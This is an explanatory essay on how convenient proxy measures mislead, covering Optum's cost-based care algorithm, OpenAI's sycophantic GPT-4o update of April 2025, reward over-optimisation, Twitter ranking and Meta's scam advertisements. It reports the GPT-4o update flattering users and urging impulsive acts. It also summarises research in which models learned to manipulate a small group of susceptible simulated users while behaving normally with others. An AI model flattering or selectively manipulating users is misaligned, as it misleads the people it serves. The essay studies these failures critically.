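Retraining helped Instacart because its label, whether a shopper found an item, was close to what the company wanted to know. American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It also had plentiful labels, but they recorded what each patient's care cost, while the hospitals wanted to know who was sick. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The error came from using cost as the label, not from gaming or a change in the data, so retraining on newer data of the same kind would have reproduced it.

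### The programme and its score

Hospitals used the score to fill high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are limited because the programmes are expensive. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, so they try to predict who those patients will be.

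The researchers did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro. Optum, which sells it, is part of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest health insurer in the United States. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but its developers deliberately left out race. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored in the top 3%. For patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it asked their own doctors to consider enrolment.

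### Sicker at the same score

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records, which is more information than outsiders usually get about a commercial algorithm. They could therefore compare each prediction with the patient's later costs and health.

At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than White patients, who had 3.8. A count treats mild high blood pressure the same as kidney failure, so the researchers also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. The researchers also checked that the programme hadn't noticeably changed these measurements, since treatment can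 distort the records, as it does with sepsis.

They then simulated enrolment without the gap. Starting at the cut-off, they replaced healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the next two patients to be swapped were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This figure measures the gap better than it forecasts enrolment, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which would not be known in advance. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top 3%.

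### Why the usual check passed

One common test for bias is calibration. It asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. If R is the score and C is the following year's cost, the algorithm passes for cost when

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White],

where E[ ] means the average among patients with that score in that group. The algorithm came close to passing for cost but failed clearly for health.

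| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. If Black patients and other patients with the same score cost the same, the Black patients must therefore be sicker. A score that predicted cost accurately for both groups was bound to understate how sick Black patients were compared with the others.

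Average spending would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients cost $8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for White patients, which a manager could easily have taken as a sign that Black patients were getting plenty of care. But they also had more chronic conditions, 1.90 compared with 1.20, so spending per condition was only about $4,400, compared with $6,300 for White patients. Black patients also went to the emergency department nearly twice as often and had fewer outpatient visits.

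Insured patients can still face obstacles to care. Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to transport, work, childcare and distrust of doctors. They also cited a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a measure of health need, because it is reliable and well recorded. The problem was broader than one product or hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar bias in models fitted to a nationally representative American survey.

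### Two equally ill patients

In the invented example below, each chronic condition costs $2,500 a year to treat if the patient has full access to care. Patients A and B are equally ill, but B gets only half as much care as A, perhaps because the clinic is far away. A care programme has two places.

The first model uses only the number of conditions. Half the patients at each level of illness have half access, so this model predicts the average cost for that level. The second model also uses data on access and predicts every patient's cost perfectly.

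| Patient | Conditions | Access to care | Actual cost | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Full | $10,000 | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| B | 4 | Half | $5,000 | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| C | 3 | Full | $7,500 | $5,625 | $7,500 |
| D | 3 | Half | $3,750 | $5,625 | $3,750 |

The first model's cost predictions are off by about $2,200 on average, but it gives the places to A and B, the two sickest patients. The second predicts every cost exactly but gives B's place to C, who is healthier. An engineer who chose between them by accuracy on cost would pick the second.

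Real claims data have no column for access to care, but a model can infer much of it from last year's spending or the number of specialist visits. The predictions therefore still reflected differences in access, even though race was not an input.

### More data on the same label

As training data grow, a well-fitted model's prediction approaches the average label among people with the same inputs. More data reduce random error but not the difference between what patients cost and what they need. A million extra records would only make the estimate of $5,000 for patient B more certain.

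Extra inputs can even make predictions of need worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved a condition under which this must happen. Among people with the same values for a model's existing inputs, adding a new input increases the mean squared error on the true outcome if predictions that use the new input have zero or negative covariance with that outcome, unless the new input leaves the predictions unchanged.

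Access meets this condition in the example because it helps predict cost but adds no information about how ill a patient is once their number of medical conditions is known. If need is measured as the cost of full treatment, the second model's mean squared error is twice the first model's. The theorem does not apply to every imperfect label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that if the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, extra information cannot hurt, as engineers usually assume.

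They tested the idea on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted cost. One used all 150 inputs, while the other used only the 128 that described current health, without past spending or demographics. The smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients, regardless of how many places were available.

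The choice of inputs can make an algorithm's bias larger or smaller, even if no choice removes it. This qualifies a claim in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide by Obermeyer and others. According to the guide, as quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), an algorithm aimed at a biased proxy will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include".

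Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, found no racial bias in two models that predicted cost. Both worked for Milliman, the actuarial firm that sells the models. They compared 135,247 Black patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people, with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black patients had 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients had 21.7. Rode and Leida thought that leaving past costs out of the models' inputs had helped.

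Their data suggest another explanation, which is that cost did not understate Black patients' recorded illness as it had in the earlier study. The two groups had almost the same number of recorded conditions, but care for Black patients cost about 7% more. The records could also have missed more illness among Black patients. Rode and Leida acknowledged that they could not count undiagnosed conditions, and they had no test results to compare. Their finding is a good reason to check each population separately, but it does not show that a model can avoid the problem just by ignoring past costs.

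### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated highest among those not used in training. Avoidable cost means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
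|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Training on chronic conditions instead of total cost captured about two-fifths more illness in the selected group and nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also captured about a quarter less spending, which matters only if the hospital wants to identify high-cost patients.

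Optum repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and Optum then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The model still did not use race as an input.

The 84% reduction is convincing evidence that the label caused most of the measured bias. It is less certain that the algorithm became 84% fairer in assessing need, because the test used chronic conditions to judge a label that already included a prediction of health. The number of recorded conditions is itself a proxy that partly depends on having seen a doctor, so it probably understates illness among people with poor access to care.

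*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-examined the choice of label. Training on health instead of cost reduced the racial gap by about 0.47 chronic conditions, in a group that averaged 1.35. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check on race alone would have missed. The health model did not show this difference. Women may use more care for reasons other than chronic illness, such as pregnancy, which would raise their costs at the same level of need.

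Hospitals can compare labels using a small sample of patient records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and found that it could identify the least biased of the three labels. The method doesn't create new labels, so someone still has to think of a better one and collect the data for it.

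Developers could instead keep the cost label and correct the predictions statistically. The study of national survey data found that simple corrections could reduce the racial difference in health among high-scoring patients. But a health label could help anyone whose costs understate their illness, including White patients with poor access to care, whom a correction between racial groups would not help.

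### When cost is the right target

Morse quoted Optum's reply in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The company said the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost", but called their conclusions misleading because the score was only one of many pieces of information that hospitals should use. It said the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

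Doctors did little to correct the score's racial bias at the hospital in the study. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the data didn't record, and administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

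Optum's argument that a cost model should predict cost is stronger. An insurer setting aside money for next year needs to know that patient B will cost $5,000, and a prediction of $10,000 would be wrong. Rode and Leida listed several such uses, including payments to private Medicare plans and transfers between insurers under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. But payments based on spending can give a plan less money for patients the health system has undertreated.

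The case for using a cost score is weaker when an insurer uses it to decide whom to help, even if the insurer's only aim is to save money. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a stand-in for need from those who want to find expensive patients and reduce spending. Developers who want to reduce spending need to know which costs they can prevent. Someone with haemophilia, for example, may need very expensive medicine however often a nurse calls. Obermeyer and colleagues noted that care programmes mainly prevent crises that lead to hospital treatment, and that these programmes increase spending on primary care.

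A model trained on avoidable cost would therefore suit an insurer that wants to cut costs better than one trained on total cost. In the researchers' experiment, it captured more of the avoidable spending and selected more Black patients. Even the chronic-conditions model captured nearly as much avoidable spending as the total-cost model, 18.2% compared with 18.7%. None of these models predicts how much a programme would save, because some emergencies happen despite good care. An insurer could measure the savings with a randomised trial.

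Problems can also arise when an organisation adopts a score for one purpose and then uses it for another. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), one insurer reported using algorithms in almost every part of its business, from care management to actuarial work. A cost score that suits actuarial work could be the wrong measure for nurses deciding which patients need care.

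### The response from Optum and regulators

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with Optum without pay and hoped to include better health measures in a future version of the algorithm. The 84% reduction came from an experiment, not from a product that hospitals had received. The researchers also offered other developers free help, according to *Research Insights*, a publication of NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

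On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health regulators sent UnitedHealth Group a letter telling it to either show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or stop using it. The Star Tribune reported that the company answered that it had designed the model to predict cost. That answer defends the model's accuracy but does not address the regulators' complaint about using past spending to decide who needed care.

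A federal rule now covers such decisions more directly. Since 1 May 2025, it has prohibited health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. The definition covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains. A score that helps a doctor decide whom to enrol seems to fall under the rule, but one that only sets payments probably does not.

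Enforcement is uncertain. Shortly before the deadline, the American College of Radiology warned in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had made its intentions less clear by reorganising and removing online guidance. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule on gender identity. The section on decision tools is not among the parts listed in HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026). In June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against racial discrimination.

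A hospital that only checked whether a tool used race as an input would have approved Impact Pro. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the more useful question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs. A hospital can ask a vendor which label it used without seeing the model's code, then compare the health of its patients with the same score.

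## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Optum trained Impact Pro on medical costs, which insurers record for every patient. OpenAI had a similarly convenient record of what users thought of ChatGPT's answers, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks under each one. In April 2025 the company used these clicks as an extra training signal for GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after it reached everyone.

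Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with users or praises them even when independent judgement or criticism would be more useful. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to the statement.

### How reward signals combine

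OpenAI explained its training method a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of ideal answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles for the model's behaviour, and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much weight each signal gets.

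In an invented example, a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's total is 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
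|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval carries more than 37.5% of the weight. In general, if the candid answer leads by a on the main signal and the flattering one leads by b on approval, the threshold is a/(a + b), here 0.3/0.8. A lead of only 0.02, as in the third row, may be enough to change the model's behavior, because the algorithm rewards the same small difference repeatedly.

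The example also shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. Suppose engineers have two new signals that each give the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If they add only one, with a weight of 25%, the candid answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. If they add both at that weight, the main signal's weight falls to 50% and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60.

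OpenAI's explanation was similar. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The company believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish how it weighted the reward signals. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported a simpler diagnosis, that the company's teams had traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

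### The tests before launch

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths and coding and also check its personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company had tested a handful of candidate versions this way. Four employees told them that users preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

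The A/B test could not independently check the new reward, because OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model to earn better clicks. If flattery was winning approval during training, it would probably win approval in the test too. A higher return rate was separate evidence that people liked HH, but not that its answers had helped them.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. However, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off, and three employees said it had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result.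 If so, managers may have had a clearer warning than OpenAI's public account suggests.

OpenAI's launch process did not include a sycophancy evaluation, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered what a malicious user might do with the model, so excessive praise for honest users would not have caused the model to fail.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good results on everything it had measured. It launched the model and later called that the wrong decision. There was some case for launching, since testers who disliked a change of tone might have had different tastes from most users. If earlier versions that "felt off" had usually turned out badly, OpenAI should have given the warning much more weight, but it hasn't published a comparison of testers' impressions with how those updates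 turned out.

### From HH back to GG

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This was much faster than retraining the model. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

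Users in the A/B test had liked HH, but many of those who complained saw its praise differently. Someone who rates a single answer may enjoy a compliment. After a weekend of compliments, or after reading that the chatbot also called other people geniuses, the same person has reason to think the praise is worthless. The most vocal users may also differ from typical ones, so the complaints do not prove that a majority disliked the update.

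The rollback removed the worst version of ChatGPT but did not restore one free of sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored model, a late-March version called GG, as having more balanced responses, but the Times reporters described it as sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

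### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. It goes back to a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) separates four ways a measure can become unreliable like this. The examples below are not theirs.

| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
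|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck or error | The version that wins an A/B test owes some of its lead to chance |
| Extremal | A relation that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it | A little encouragement helps a learner, but constant praise tells them nothing |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the target | Good answers earn thumbs-up clicks, but a compliment can earn a click without improving the answer |
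| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | A site owner buys links to rise in search results |

Causal and extremal failures fit the known facts about HH better than the other explanations do. Chance could have made HH look better than it was, especially since OpenAI picked it from several candidates, but that would not explain why it flattered people. There is also no sign that users clicked in order to corrupt the model. Causal and extremal failures call for different remedies. If a single compliment raises approval without making an answer more useful, OpenAI should correct the approval signal for any amount of praise. If moderate warmth helps and only large amounts do harm, a limit on warmth would be enough. OpenAI could find out which is true by showing users the same advice with different amounts of praise and later checking what they did with it.

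### When more training makes answers worse

Reward over-optimisation occurs when further training keeps raising a model's score but makes its answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reports the best-known early experiment. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, a program that scores answers, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose for a while and then fell.

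One of their methods generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, they found that the change in the judge's score was approximately

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original (the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β are constants estimated from the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best point is d = 5, where the gain is 2.5, and by d = 10 the model is no better than at the start. Someone who looked only at the imitation's score would see steady improvement throughout. Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe. The judge was itself a model, though, so the experiment measured the loss of agreement with that model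 and not with people.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) later studied combined rewards, which are closer to OpenAI's method, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They found that the point at which a signal stops being useful depends on how the signals are correlated, and they proposed training with constraints so that the model isn't rewarded for pushing any signal beyond its useful range. A simple cap has a similar effect in the business-plan example. If approval above 0.6 adds nothing to the reward, the flattering answer's 0.9 counts as 0.6, and that answer scores higher only when approval carries more than 60% of the weight, compared with 37.5% without the cap.

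Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only about 2% of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the models could learn to manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Real users may react differently, but the result is a good reason to check more than the average rating in an A/B test.

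OpenAI has not published the data needed to tell whether over-optimisation contributed to HH's flattery. Its own explanation was about how the reward signals were weighted, which is a different fault. If the combined reward favours flattery, training encourages it from the first day, and stopping earlier would only have limited the effect.

### What flattery does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The problem was not confined to OpenAI, and it was older than the April update. An earlier version of the study with the same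 title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the November 2024 release of GPT-4o.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In all three experiments, people rated the supportive answers 9% to 15% better, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. A warmer or cooler tone made no significant difference to how right people felt.

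A weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot. In the live chat, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more self-righteous. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged the gap and explained that readers had often taken "neutral" replies as approval.

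Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee (2026), did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In an experiment with 1,099 people, talking once to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to the neutral one. These outcomes differ slightly from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but the finding supports the suspicion that the critical chatbot accounted for part of their result.

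Longer use had a small effect on people's satisfaction with their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of three chatbots or to none for three weeks, and those with a chatbot talked to it every other day about personal matters. At the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with other people. The researchers had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating.

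Whether users rate flattering chatbots higher depends on what they compare them with. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

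In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with objective instructions, with two sets of sycophantic instructions, and with none. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time with the objective instructions, 59.6% with none, and 8.7% with the more sycophantic set. About 400 people then each discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the one without instructions.

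Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small advantage for flattery, because each study had about 50 people per version. The ordinary model was also already agreeable, siding with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. Their results suggest that training on approval could do harm by penalising candour, even if people do not reward extra praise. However, the finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so people who preferred the less accurate assistants did not produce worse work in that task.

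### What Twitter users wanted to see

Social networks had a similar problem before chatbots did. They rank posts by engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent looking, because it is much easier to record than what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap between the two on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

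The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

| Tweets chosen by the algorithm, compared with the latest tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets (all subjects) | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets (political only) | −0.18 |
| The author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| The author was hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |

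Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so by that measure it was a clear success. Yet users valued its choices only slightly more overall, and they valued its political choices less.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side and left hostility towards the other side about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from opponents. Still, asking people what they want does not remove their preference for agreement. The thumbs-up ratings that helped to produce HH were also stated opinions.

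### The case for approval and return rates

User approval is informative. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored its users would miss many bad answers. User feedback also helped expose the problems with HH within two days. It is sensible to keep using approval as a signal, but to limit its influence and check it against other measures.

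Some people also value validation and miss it when it goes. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with the less validating GPT-5, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They missed a version that came after the rollback, so their complaints do not show that anyone wanted HH itself. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) records users who credited the chatbot's validation with improving their mental health, and others who no longer knew which of its answers to believe because it would support any position.

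In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people did what they came for, and that daily, weekly or monthly return visits show the product is "useful enough to come back to". This has some merit, since people tend to abandon a tool that keeps failing them. A return rate is also a better measure than hours of use, which rise when a chatbot takes longer to answer a simple question.

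But OpenAI's own HH is a counterexample. The company withdrew it even though, according to the four employees, it had raised the daily return rate. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not establish that heavy use caused those outcomes, because lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, the users who return most often, and so look most satisfied by this measure, could include many who are doing badly.

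OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It had also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Meeting a target for daily users does not require flattery, but having one makes a reliable guardrail metric for sycophancy more important. When the Science study appeared in March 2026, none of the companies commented directly on it, but OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

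### HH and the lawsuits

OpenAI has acknowledged that the update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, that user feedback probably contributed to this, and that it launched the update despite testers' doubts. The daily return figures come from anonymous employees, although four of them agreed. Claims that the update caused deaths or breakdowns are much harder to support.

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases are not evidence about the April update in particular, because HH was fully in service for only about four days and many of the conversations lasted weeks or months. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued after his suicide, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before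 HH's release. His case and others like it do raise serious questions about GPT-4o in general, including GG, and about safeguards that OpenAI admitted could weaken in long conversations.

The number of crises does not show how many ChatGPT caused, either. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill without a chatbot. The company published no comparable figure for HH.

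OpenAI may be able to learn more from its A/B test because it chose at random which users received HH. If it still has the conversations, it could compare signs of distress in that group with those among users who kept the old version. But detecting rare harms requires large groups. At a rate of 0.07%, two groups of 100,000 people would each have about 70 cases. A doubling in one group would be obvious, but a 10% increase would add only seven cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

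## Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Meta had internal estimates of how many scam advertisements Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were showing and how much money the advertisements brought in, whereas OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released HH. According to internal documents, Meta also limited how much revenue its staff could give up to remove the advertisements.

The documents come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions and date from 2021 to 2025. Reuters described them in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* in November 2025 and published more in December. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents presented "a selective view".

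### Internal estimates and Meta's replies

| Meta's internal documents, according to Reuters | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate advertisements. The true figure was lower, but Stone would not give it |
| Users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, worth about $7 billion a year | Reuters quoted no specific reply |
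| Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud | Reuters quoted no specific reply |
| Suspected advertisers below that level paid higher prices | The aim was to make them less competitive. Tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue |
| In the first half of 2025, enforcement could cost no more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
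| Leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent | This is not company policy |

The $7 billion covers only scams with clear signs of fraud, while the $16 billion also covers illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. Later accounts sometimes confuse the two figures. CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California* repeats a county statement that calls the $7 billion "violating revenue", which is Meta's term for the broader category.

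Managers took the 10.1% estimate seriously enough to base targets on it, though Stone may be right that it was too high. They planned to reduce the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

### From a fraud score to a user's screen

The documents describe a process with four steps:

1. Automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud.
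2. If the probability is 95% or more, Meta bans the advertiser.
3. If it is lower but still suspicious, the advertiser has to pay more to win the auction for advertising space.
4. Personalisation then selects people who are likely to be interested, so those who have clicked on scams tend to see more of them.

Suppose 100 advertisers each have a 90% probability of being fraudulent. None of them reaches 95%, so about 90 scammers keep running to spare about 10 honest firms. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the scores are accurate.)

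Whether this is a reasonable trade-off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability of fraud, H the harm from leaving one scammer in business, and C the harm from banning one honest firm. A ban does more good than harm when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or when p exceeds C/(C + H). A 95% threshold is right only if banning an honest firm is 19 times as harmful as letting a scammer continue.

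A wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that finds most of its customers on Facebook, so a company should not ban advertisers on mild suspicion. But a scammer can take many people's savings, and it is hard to see why sparing one honest shop justifies leaving 19 scammers in business. The threshold makes more sense if the company counts only its own revenue, because scammers also pay for their advertisements.

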